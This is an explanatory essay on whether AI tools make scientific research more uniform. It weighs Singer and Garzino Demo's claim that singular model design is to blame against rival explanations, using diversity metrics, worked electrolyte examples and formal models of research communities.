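# Does AI make research more uniform by nature, or because of how it is designed?

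## What homogenisation means and how it is measured

In the study of science, homogenisation is a fall in the variety of questions, methods, ideas or conclusions across a research community. Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, suggest hypotheses, analyse data and review papers, and they disagree about whether this makes research more uniform. One view is that AI tools narrow research because scientists drift towards whatever the tools do well. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that the narrowing comes only from building and using AI as one best general model, and that developers could build it differently.

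The disagreement is hard to settle partly because people cite such different evidence. Some point to a chatbot that gives the same answer twice, some to two companies' chatbots that give the same answer as each other, and others to a discipline whose papers cluster around fewer topics.

### Messeri and Crockett's warning

The debate goes back to *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, an article that Messeri, an anthropologist, and Crockett, a psychologist, published in *Nature* in March 2024. They reviewed what scientists had written about their hopes for AI. Some scientists wanted AI to digest the literature and propose hypotheses. Others wanted it to replace human participants or fill in missing data, analyse datasets too large for people, or judge papers and grant proposals. Messeri and Crockett worry mostly that, if these hopes come true, AI-assisted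 research will become so productive that it crowds out other kinds of research.

The metaphor of a scientific monoculture comes from farming. A farmer who grows a single crop gains efficiency but risks losing the whole harvest to one pest. In a scientific monoculture, one way of producing knowledge has displaced the alternatives, so everyone shares its errors.

Messeri and Crockett describe two kinds of monoculture. The first, a monoculture of knowing, is a narrowing of questions and methods. Suppose researchers are looking for a new battery electrolyte, the material that carries ions (charged atoms or molecules) between a battery's two electrodes. Their AI tool can rank a million liquids by predicted conductivity in an afternoon, but is little help in working out why a promising material fails after three winters in a car. If journals and funders reward quick results, laboratories will rank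 liquids and put off studying why materials fail. Something similar has happened without AI. Messeri and Crockett note that when psychologists moved their studies online, questionnaires in which people report on themselves became more common than measures of behaviour, because questionnaires are easier to run that way.

In a monoculture of knowers, research draws on a narrower range of standpoints, the backgrounds and training that lead researchers to notice different things. An electrochemist may want an electrolyte that conducts well, a fire-safety engineer one that does not burn, and a geologist one that needs no scarce metal. If all three question the same AI system and treat its framing as neutral, they will all adopt that framing, which reflects the system's training data and developers.

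The narrowing is also hard for researchers themselves to notice. Messeri and Crockett use the term "illusion of exploratory breadth" for scientists' belief that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. The team that has ranked a million liquids has good reason to feel thorough, but it may never notice that it did not consider solids.

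Messeri and Crockett's article is limited as evidence because it is a conceptual argument, supported by analogies and studies of human teams, and doesn't measure any narrowing caused by AI. They also grant that any new tool can create a monoculture when scientists rush to use it, and they remind readers that AI "is not a monolith". But they argue that the danger would remain even with competent users and better models, because productivity makes the monoculture spread, and that purely technical fixes are likely to miss it. They therefore disagree with anyone who thinks that building AI differently would solve the problem.

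### One model, several models, a whole field

Suppose forty laboratories each ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for ten hypotheses about electrolytes. Sameness can arise at three points.

Within-model diversity is how much repeated answers from one model differ from each other. It is low if a laboratory gets ten rewordings of one idea. Between-model diversity is how much answers from different models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this was lacking. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, models from companies in different countries, produced several of the same phrases. A third kind of diversity is the variety of what the forty laboratories go on to study and publish, and only a fall in this is homogenisation in the full sense. James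 Evans and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and report that the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.

Diversity within a model, between models and across a field can vary independently. If forty laboratories each use a different model, and each model has a single, different idea, there is no diversity within any model but the field still has forty ideas to try. If every model instead returns the same ten good ideas, each laboratory sees plenty of variety, but the field has ten ideas instead of four hundred. A field can also narrow while its models remain very different, because all the laboratories have moved to questions that suit AI of any make. That would be a monoculture of knowing, and replacing one model with twenty would not obviously fix it. A field can also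 stay varied when its models are similar, since chemists can ignore or rework what a model suggests.

A finding about one of these levels is therefore at best a hint about the others. Ecologists have long made a similar distinction between the variety of species within one wood, the differences between woods, and the variety across the whole region. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, apply this distinction to language models and report variety within each model, between the models' average answers, and across all answers pooled.

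### Where a model's answers come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Asked for an electrolyte hypothesis, it might write four more requests, as if continuing an exam paper.

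Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with suitable answers. In the next step, preference optimisation, people or another model compare answers, and the developers shift the model towards the preferred ones. Developers may also train the model on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. Each stage, including pretraining, could make outputs more alike. Competing companies may pretrain on much the same text. If raters like clear and familiar proposals, preference optimisation will make the model less likely to suggest an odd but defensible electrolyte.

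A finished model can still answer the same question differently each time, because the software usually samples each token at random according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. A token with probability *p* at temperature 1 has a probability proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T* at temperature *T*. Suppose the model is about to name a family of solvents and, at temperature 1, gives "carbonate" a probability of 0.6, "ether" 0.3 and "nitrile" 0.1. At temperature 2 these become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

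Two other common settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, the settings Jiang and colleagues used for their main results, "carbonate" and "ether" together reach 0.9, so "nitrile" will never appear in that position, however many times the laboratory asks. Users accept this because unlikely tokens are often wrong, and high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

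### Similarity scores and their baseline

To compare thousands of answers, researchers need a score for how similar two texts are in meaning. They use an embedding model to turn each text into a list of several hundred or more numbers, which they treat as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score for semantic similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

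Jiang and colleagues gave each model 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. These scores are high compared with those for random pairs of answers to different requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2.

But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this baseline is very easy to beat, because two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format even when their ideas differ. A fairer baseline is a pair of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that describes time as a river and another that describes it as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in the original study's data by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the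 idea in each answer. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

Some convergence remains, since ordinary pairs of answers to one request exceeded a similarity of 0.8 roughly two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline. Nobody has the equivalent figure for people yet. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid respondents, but they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and did not use it. In the electrolyte search, a similarity of 0.7 between two proposals does not indicate that they are the same, because one may concern a polymer and the other a ceramic.

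### Counting distinct ideas with the Vendi score

An average similarity is also hard to interpret. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) offer a number with a plainer meaning, again from ecology. If one species makes up 99% of the trees in a forest, the effective number of species is little more than one, however many species the forest contains. The Vendi score is the same kind of effective number for any collection of items.

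The calculation starts from a table of the similarities between all *n* items, with 1s on the diagonal. Divide every entry by *n* and find the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the collection lies along each independent direction of variation. They add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a forest. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

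For example, five of ten electrolyte hypotheses might propose a fluorinated solvent and the other five a ceramic, with only the wording differing within each group. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 across groups, two eigenvalues equal 0.5 and the other eight are zero. The entropy is then ln 2, so the score is 2, meaning that the ten hypotheses count as two.

Other arrangements of ten hypotheses give the following values. The middle column is the average dissimilarity (1 minus the average similarity over all entries in the table), a more common measure.

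| Ten hypotheses | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one | 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Nine copies of one, plus one unrelated | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| Two unrelated groups of five copies | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Two unrelated groups of five, similarity 0.9 inside each | 0.54 | 3.0 |
| Five unrelated pairs of copies | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| Ten unrelated hypotheses | 0.90 | 10.0 |
| Ten different hypotheses, similarity 0.7 between any two | 0.27 | 3.2 |

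Going from five distinct ideas to ten doubles the Vendi score but barely changes the average dissimilarity between ideas. Friedman and Dieng found a real example of this difference when they compared programs that generate candidate molecules. One program ranked among the most varied by average dissimilarity but last by Vendi score, because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

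The table also shows why a Vendi score is not a literal count of ideas. Two groups score about two only when the members of each group are nearly identical. At a similarity of 0.9 within each group, the small remaining differences raise the score to about three. The last row shows a more serious problem: if different answers to one question have a baseline similarity of about 0.7, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, ten different hypotheses score 3.2, barely more than two unrelated groups of five with a similarity of 0.9 inside each. Scores are worth comparing only when they come from the same number of answers to the same question and use the same embedding model.

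Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures. They built collections of 10,000 items in which one property increased in five steps: the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, or the distance between them. They then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. They advise against using average pairwise distance at all, although Jiang and colleagues and many others rely on its inverse, average similarity. As an all-round choice they recommend a measure called graph entropy, followed by the Vendi score. On real text, no measure was reliable for all three properties, and results for individual measures could change with the embedding model. The real text consisted of single sentences from English Wikipedia, so it is unknown how well the findings apply to paragraph-long hypotheses.

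### Why variety alone is no merit

Friedman and Dieng point out that random noise gets a high Vendi score, so researchers should also report a measure of quality. Ten random strings of chemical names, for example, would score near ten, but no chemist would test any of them. In Friedman and Dieng's test on image captions, a method that forces a captioning model to vary its output raised the diversity scores but lowered the captions' agreement with human-written ones.

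A subtler problem is that a diversity score can rise because the wording is more varied, even if the ideas are not. Schaeffer and colleagues told fifteen models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Across the pooled answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi score rose from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change well within what chance could produce. The labelling model could not classify about four in ten of the reworded answers, so the true change might be larger, but the near-tripling of the score clearly did not reflect a similar increase in ideas.

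Agreement can also be a good outcome. If one electrolyte is better than the rest, the search succeeds when all forty laboratories end up using it. Agreement is harmful when the laboratories settle on one before anyone has tried the alternatives, or when they all settle on the wrong one for the same reason.

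## The case for blaming singular design, and the rival explanations

If forty laboratories all choose the same wrong electrolyte, the remedy depends on why they chose it. Singer and Garzino Demo blame singular design, the pursuit of one best model. They are optimistic about AI and defend the ambition to build systems that outperform people in every field. Their argument about homogenisation takes up only a few paragraphs of their paper, as a reply to Messeri and Crockett.

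### How the argument runs

The argument starts with how people build and picture AI. Companies compete to release the most capable model. Models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, so companies enlarge one model instead of combining several. Public tests rank individual models. Forecasters ask when "the" first artificial general intelligence will arrive, and most safety researchers picture a single superintelligent system.

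Singer and Garzino Demo then treat monoculture as a form of groupthink, in which the members of a uniform group agree too early on assumptions they already share. Intelligent people do this too. Nearly every major economic model failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis, they argue, because economists made the same assumptions about market stability and the distribution of risk. Since groupthink comes from how a group is organised, a better-organised group can avoid it.

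Singer and Garzino Demo argue that science already encourages dissent by giving outsized credit to successful dissenters, which gives researchers a reason to pursue unpopular ideas. Their example is research on peptic ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed stomach acid, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept the bacterial hypothesis alive until new evidence vindicated it in the 1980s. A community of AI models could work in the same way if developers rewarded models for diverging. Developers could also build the models with different data, training objectives and network designs. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that homogenisation results from "singular design choices that we can avoid".

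### Weak points in the steps

The paper's own list of current models complicates the case for blaming singular design. It has seven entries, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, each from a different company. Even if each company wants to build the one best model, researchers have seven to choose from. If these models reasoned differently, a community that used all of them would get variety without anybody having planned it. Singular design therefore explains uniformity only if companies that each aim for the best model end up with much the same model, which may be true but has to be measured.

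Economists had many models before the 2008 crisis, but the models failed together because they shared assumptions, so having many models is not enough to prevent shared errors. Singer and Garzino Demo accept this. They reject "mixture of experts" designs, in which one model sends each piece of text to a few of its specialised parts, because the parts train together towards one objective and share blind spots. They also think it isn't enough to tell a model to criticise its own reasoning, since the critic has the same gaps in its training data. Yet they suggest that two copies of one model can supply useful diversity if one reasons as an economist and the other as a political theorist. This is hard to reconcile with their objection to self-criticism, because the two copies also share those gaps.

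Groupthink also seems a doubtful explanation for the similarity between language models. People in a group converge partly because they influence each other, but the models Jiang and colleagues compared answered separately and still produced similar text. Changing how models communicate would not remove a similarity that exists before they communicate. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can build models that differ in substance. Singer and Garzino Demo expect a transformer, the standard network design for language models, to make different mistakes from a system that incorporates formal logic. They report no experiment on this and rely instead on theorems and simulations about groups of problem solvers.

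The ulcer story has a factual problem, because researchers had apparently dropped the bacterial hypothesis before the influential study that supposedly discredited it. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the years just before that study. Of 162 papers, 145 contained the string "acid" and only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Not everyone had settled on acid, since some researchers were studying stress, inherited factors or an "ulcer personality". Surgeons also had a treatment that seemed to work, cutting the nerve responsible for acid secretion. The episode still shows that a neglected idea can turn out to be right. But it also shows that a field can pursue a variety of ideas and still miss the answer, and that it can neglect a good hypothesis without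 AI being involved.

### Three meanings of "inherent"

Sameness could be inherent in AI even if developers can avoid it by building a varied population of models. Paint keeps iron from rusting in damp air, but the iron still has a tendency to rust. Whether being able to avoid sameness is evidence that it isn't inherent depends on what "inherent" means.

The claim that AI makes research more uniform by nature could mean that any possible AI would do so. One counterexample would refute that, such as two programs that pick experiments at random from different lists. Singer and Garzino Demo are right in this sense, but few people disagree with them. Even Messeri and Crockett grant that AI is not a monolith.

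A more interesting claim is that any system that learns by predicting the human record will produce sameness. In *The Denario project*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility about their own research assistant, Denario, which can take a study from idea to draft paper. They point out that research agents are "by design trained on broadly similar bodies of knowledge" and wonder whether this biases agents towards what Thomas Kuhn called normal science, meaning routine work within an accepted framework.

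Denario had difficulty proposing new research questions. In one materials-science evaluation with broad instructions, every run that finished scored only one out of three for novel insights. Denario is a team of specialised agents, and its developers use models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but this variety did not solve the problem. This is only weak evidence that variety fails to prevent uniformity, because the agents mostly divide up the work rather than pursue rival ideas, and because unoriginal proposals can still differ from each other. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think that better design, different incentives and human involvement could reduce the bias.

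A model can learn to predict the record without always repeating its most common answer. Suppose that 60% of relevant papers propose a carbonate solvent, 30% an ether and 10% a nitrile. A perfect predictor, sampled at temperature 1, would reproduce those shares. Two of its answers would name different families 54% of the time, as would two randomly chosen papers. At temperature 0.5 the figure falls to 35%, so in this case the narrowing within a model comes from the sampling setting. But two perfect predictors of the same record would have identical shares, so switching between them would add no variety. This kind of learning could therefore inherently make models similar to each other, even if it doesn't inherently narrow the answers of any one model.

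"Inherent" could also mean true of language models as companies now build and sell them. Singer and Garzino Demo can accept that these models narrow research, since they blame how companies build them. They disagree with the critics about systems that learn from the human record in general, and settling that disagreement requires knowing why today's models are alike.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for the uniformity is that everyone uses the same model. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), a common prediction in earlier work on homogenisation is that researchers' analytical choices become more correlated the more they rely on the same model. If this fully explains the uniformity, the laboratories can fix it immediately by using different models.

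That won't help much if developers all build their models the same way. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026), AI systems already tend to converge on similar architectures, training regimes and evaluation criteria. More concretely, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes companies licensing the same base models, so that products with different names share the same design choices. This explanation is the closest to Singer and Garzino Demo's view. If it is right, models will diverge once developers change the data and the training. But building models in similar ways does not make them alike in everything. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some providers' models scoring higher overall than others,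 and from models reacting differently to particular texts.

A third possibility is that models favour typical answers because they learn from a common record. If carbonates dominate the literature on electrolytes, developers who work independently and use different architectures will still produce models that tend to suggest carbonates. On this view, two models should give similar answers even if they learn from entirely different papers, provided the papers come from the same literature and the models learn to produce likely text.

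Good models might also agree because they are right. If so, they should agree most on correct answers, while their mistakes should vary. A fall in diversity would then be a sign of progress, as it sometimes was in a simulation in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026). Uniform AI advice cut the simulated community's diversity by 25% on average. Moderate use of the advice still led to better solutions when the problem split into independent parts, but it helped little or did harm when the parts depended on each other.

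Finally, institutions and available data may push researchers toward similar work, whatever the models suggest. Laboratories compete for the same grants, submit to the same journals and often reuse the same public datasets. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues note that AI makes it easy to produce papers that conform to existing views, which is useful to researchers whose careers depend on publication counts. If this explains the narrowing, more varied models will give researchers more varied suggestions but hardly change what they publish.

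These explanations can all be partly true. Singer and Garzino Demo's case is strongest if most of the sameness comes from a single model or a common recipe. It is weaker if the sameness comes from the common record, because developers would then have to change how models learn. If institutions are the main cause, the case misses it, and if the models agree because they are right, there is little to fix.

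### An experiment to separate them

The ideal experiment would independently vary the number of models, the overlap in their training data and their training objective. Researchers would train several models of the same size from scratch, some on the same documents and others on separate, randomly chosen portions of the same literature. They would train some models only to predict text, and would also reward others for good answers that differ from those of the other models. In each condition, either one model or four would generate a total of forty electrolyte hypotheses, with the same sampling settings.

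Every model would need the same amount of training text. Otherwise the models trained on separate portions would have less text, and their answers might vary only for that reason. The instructions would also have to leave the same decisions to the model each time. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), AI coding assistants appear to standardise the style and details of code but not the overall approach. The author interprets this to mean that programmers' own choices stay diverse, while those they leave to the model converge on common defaults.

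The researchers also need to compare diversity among hypotheses of equal quality. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), incorrect attempts accounted for much of the diversity in models' reasoning, especially for base models. Chemists should therefore test the hypotheses, or at least rate them without knowing which model produced them. To check the influence of institutions, the researchers would also have to follow what the laboratories went on to study and publish.

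Training the largest models many times would be expensive, so researchers would probably use small ones. The results might not carry over to the models that scientists use.

### A worked example

A convenient measure for this experiment is the chance that two randomly drawn hypotheses belong to different families. If *pᵢ* is the share of hypotheses in family *i*, and the first hypothesis goes back into the pool before the second draw, then

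D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

When every model supplies the same number of hypotheses, total diversity is the average D within the models plus a between-model part, which measures how far each model's shares are from the pooled shares.

Suppose four models each supply ten hypotheses, of which seven propose carbonates, one an ether, one a nitrile and one a ceramic. D within each model is 1 − (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.48. The pool of forty has the same shares, so total D is also 0.48 and the between-model part is zero. A single model that supplied all forty in these proportions would give the same total D.

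Now suppose that each model favours a different family, proposing seven hypotheses from it and one from each of the others. D within each model is still 0.48, but the pool now has ten hypotheses from each family, so the total is 1 − 4 × 0.0625 = 0.75 and the between-model part is 0.27. A single model that spread its hypotheses evenly across the families would also reach 0.75, all of it within the model, so the total alone is not enough to determine whether a community needs several models.

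The table shows the result to expect under each explanation alone when four models replace one that scores 0.48. Real results would probably fall between 0.48 and 0.75.

| Cause of the sameness | Same documents | Separate documents | Separate documents and a reward for differing | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Any separately trained model adds variety |
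| Models share one recipe | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Changing the training objective alone may also help |
| A common record favours typical answers | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.75 | The added hypotheses work as often as the old ones |
| Good models converge on the truth | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.75 | The added hypotheses mostly fail |
| Institutions and data steer everyone | Any value | Any value | Any value | Published work stays at 0.48 |

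The common record and the truth are explanations that fit the same numbers in the table, so only a test of quality can separate them. If only carbonates work, removing the failures leaves only carbonates in both the narrow and the varied pool, which means the extra variety was error. If all four families work equally well, the gap between 0.48 and 0.75 remains after the test. Institutions could also make research more uniform. Suppose 28 of the forty laboratories have money and equipment only for carbonates, and four can work only on each of the other families. Published work then has a diversity of 0.48 whatever the models propose.

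Jiang and colleagues found similarity between different models. This is evidence against the idea that the only problem is everyone using the same model, but it doesn't show which of the other explanations is right.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, divided the variation in originality scores by source, but not the variation in the ideas themselves. They asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 answers to each. The choice of model accounted for 40.94% of the variation in scores, the prompt for 36.43%, and repeated sampling from one model for 10.56%. The remaining 12.07% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. Two models can earn the same score with entirely different ideas, and one can outscore another even when many of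 their ideas are the same, so the large share for the choice of model doesn't show that different models supply different ideas.

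## Formal models of research communities that use AI

Singer and Garzino Demo rely on theorems and simulations that are mostly older than chatbots, and people who worry about AI monocultures cite some of the same works. In each, researchers invent a simple community, give its members rules for choosing what to try next, and work out how often the members reach a good answer.

### Why the ten best can lose to ten at random

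Hong and Page (2004) simulated a group whose members search in turns, and published the results as *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The options they search could be 2,000 electrolyte recipes arranged in a circle, each with a random quality score. A problem solver is a list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 checks the recipe three places ahead and moves there if it scores higher. It then checks seven places ahead of wherever it now is, then twelve, then three again, and stops when three checks in a row bring no improvement. The next solver starts from that recipe. Hong and Page ranked all 6,840 possible solvers by the average score they reach alone. Ten solvers picked at random did better as a group than the ten highest-ranked solvers.

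The group of best solvers loses because its members are too similar. The mathematician Thompson reran the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) and printed the groups from one run. Three of her ten best solvers had steps of 6, 10 and 17 in different orders, so wherever one of them got stuck, the other two were stuck as well. The ten best solvers together used only 10 of the 20 step sizes, while ten random solvers used 19.

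Thompson herself attributed the random group's advantage to randomness, not diversity. Hong and Page measured diversity by comparing solvers position by position, so that (1, 2, 5) and (1, 4, 5) differ in one place. On this measure, Thompson's random group scored 131 out of a possible 135, and the group of the ten best solvers scored 120. If diversity were the cause, groups with the full 135 should have performed better still, but they performed worse than the median of 200 random groups.

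Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that this score doesn't measure the diversity that matters, which is how much of the range of steps a group covers together. The solvers (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) differ in every position but can't help each other, because they all use the same three steps. Ten solvers can score 135 with only ten step sizes in total, no more than Thompson's ten best used. Singer seems to be right, although picking at random is still a simple way to get coverage when nobody knows which solvers complement each other. Even *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, a defence of Hong and Page that dismisses Thompson's mathematical criticisms, finds considerable value in her discussion of randomisation.

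Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Thompson considers trivial. They assume that every solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other solver can always make progress from there, and that copies of one solver do no better together than one does alone. The theorem also requires that no two recipes have the same score, a condition Thompson added after finding a counterexample to the published version. These assumptions almost immediately imply that the whole pool always finds the best recipe, while copies of the best solver sometimes fail. Thompson objects that this compares a varied group with copies of one applicant, which no employer could hire.

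But a laboratory can easily run fifty copies of one AI model, so the theorem fits AI better than it fits staff. The fit is still imperfect, because copies of one language model can give different answers. The theorem also assumes that some other model can always make progress where one is stuck, which is disputed for the models that companies now sell.

The simulation result depends on the scores being random, so that a recipe's score can't be predicted from its neighbours' scores. When neighbouring recipes have similar scores, groups of the best performers do better, unless there are many more step sizes to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that their models can't be used to predict reliably when it will. The philosopher Mayo-Wilson concludes from the result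 only that it is not a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team. Singer and Garzino Demo need a stronger conclusion, since they recommend diversity for science in general.

### Settling too early

Hong and Page's solvers know exactly how good each recipe is. In two papers, published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities that have to learn this from noisy data. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model and tests how far its results extend.

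Suppose ten laboratories choose between an established electrolyte, which works in 50% of trials, and a new one, which works in either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each laboratory starts with a random degree of belief that the new one is better. In every round it runs 1,000 trials of whichever electrolyte it favours, then updates its belief by Bayes' rule on its own results and those of its contacts. The new electrolyte is in fact better, but if every laboratory goes back to the old one, nobody collects more data on the new one and the mistake is permanent.

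This can easily happen. Take a laboratory that is 51% confident in the new electrolyte and hears from a contact that it worked in only 490 of 1,000 trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the laboratory's odds by

(0.501 / 0.499)^(490 − 510) ≈ 0.92

The odds fall from 1.04 to 0.96 and the laboratory's confidence falls to 49%, so it stops testing the new electrolyte, even though that one is better. A result that bad or worse comes up about a quarter of the time. If all ten laboratories see every result, one unlucky run can make many of them abandon the new electrolyte at once. In a ring, where each laboratory hears only from its two neighbours, some are likely to keep testing it long enough to collect better data. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities take longer to agree but are more often right. Communities whose members start with stubborn opinions have the same advantage. Both arrangements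 preserve transient diversity, which is variety that lasts while a community searches for an answer and disappears once it has found one.

An AI system that reads everyone's results and summarises them for everyone would presumably act like extra connections in this model. How much this matters depends on how often the effect occurs. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten laboratories, the ring's advantage fell below 2% when the new electrolyte worked in 51% of trials, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank with more laboratories or more trials per round. A fully connected community of 100 laboratories found the better electrolyte 99.12% of the time, even when the two electrolytes worked in 50% and 50.1% of trials. A ring of 100 always found it, but took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

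So reduced communication helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. In a related model, where laboratories sometimes try the option they consider worse, reduced communication even makes communities do worse on hard problems. The need for some transient diversity is more robust, and holds in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. This supports Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal to reward dissent among AI models, which does not require restricting what the models share.

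Communities can also settle on an approach too early when the data has no noise. David Lazer and Allan Friedman showed this in 2007 with simulated searchers who can measure exactly how well an approach works but can only improve it in small steps. When the searchers copy successful neighbours more often, they improve faster at first, but the whole group is more likely to get stuck on an approach that no small change can improve.

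### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

In these models, people settle early because they learn from each other. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared tool can do harm even if its users never communicate. In their model, two employers hire in a random order. Each ranks the applicants, either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that gives both the same ranking, and hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

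A small example shows how this can go wrong. Two laboratories have three electrolytes to choose from, and only one works. Each laboratory tests one electrolyte, and the second to choose can't pick the one already taken. Each laboratory's own ranking puts the working electrolyte first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An AI system's ranking puts it first 66% of the time, second 20% and third 14%, so the AI system is more accurate than either laboratory.

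If both laboratories rely on the AI system, they test its top two choices and find the working electrolyte 86% of the time. If both use their own judgement, the laboratory that chooses first misses it 40% of the time. The second laboratory then finds it if it ranks the working electrolyte above the remaining dud, which happens 70% of the time. It ranks the working electrolyte first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first laboratory has already taken the dud ranked above it. Both laboratories therefore miss the working electrolyte 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so together they find it 88% of the time.

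| Rankings in use | Each laboratory's chance of finding it | Chance that either finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| One uses AI, one its own judgement | 48.2% with AI, 41.9% without | 90.1% |
| Both use the same AI system | 43.0% | 86.0% |
| Each uses a different AI system, equally accurate, with independent errors | 45.9% | 91.8% |

Each laboratory does better with the AI system whatever the other does. It gains 4.2 percentage points if the other relies on its own judgement, and 1.1 points if the other uses AI. So both adopt it, and both end up with 43% instead of the 44% they would have had without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower. The last row of the table supports Singer and Garzino Demo's view, since the harm disappears when the laboratories each use a different,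 equally good AI system. This requires the two systems to make independent errors.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur when two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings have different top choices, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its runner-up. Second, whoever chooses second must do better when the first chooser's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate people's own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both choosers would adopt, even though their combined results would be better if both used their own judgement.

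The proof does not establish that the loss is large. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, three employers who share an algorithm get an average value of about 0.551 each, against 0.552 without it. In another, the loss is about 4%. They also describe a standard model of ranking errors in which sharing makes no difference, and a case with 15 applicants in which an employer does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk".

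That conclusion may not apply to research, because two laboratories can test the same electrolyte, whereas two employers can't hire the same person. If both laboratories in the example test their first choice, at least one finds the working electrolyte 84% of the time when they use their own judgement, but only 66% of the time when they share the AI system. Neither laboratory would notice the problem from its own results, because each is right more often with AI.

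### The NK landscape

Fazelpour and colleagues simulate a whole research community with an AI adviser. Their model uses an NK landscape, in which a research strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions. Each decision contributes an amount that depends on that decision and *K* others, and the strategy's score is the average of these contributions. If *K* is zero, a laboratory can improve each decision separately. As *K* grows, changing one decision alters the value of more of the others.

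Suppose a laboratory must decide separately whether to switch to a new solvent, a new salt and a new electrode. Each decision's contribution to the score depends on the other two decisions, so *K* is 2. If the laboratory makes all three switches, the contributions might be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which average to a score of 0.9. If it then goes back to the old electrode, all three contributions change, perhaps to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the score drops to 0.3. The eight possible strategies might score as follows.

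| Solvent and salt | Old electrode | New electrode |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvent, old salt | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New solvent, old salt | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Old solvent, new salt | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New solvent, new salt | 0.3 | 0.9 |

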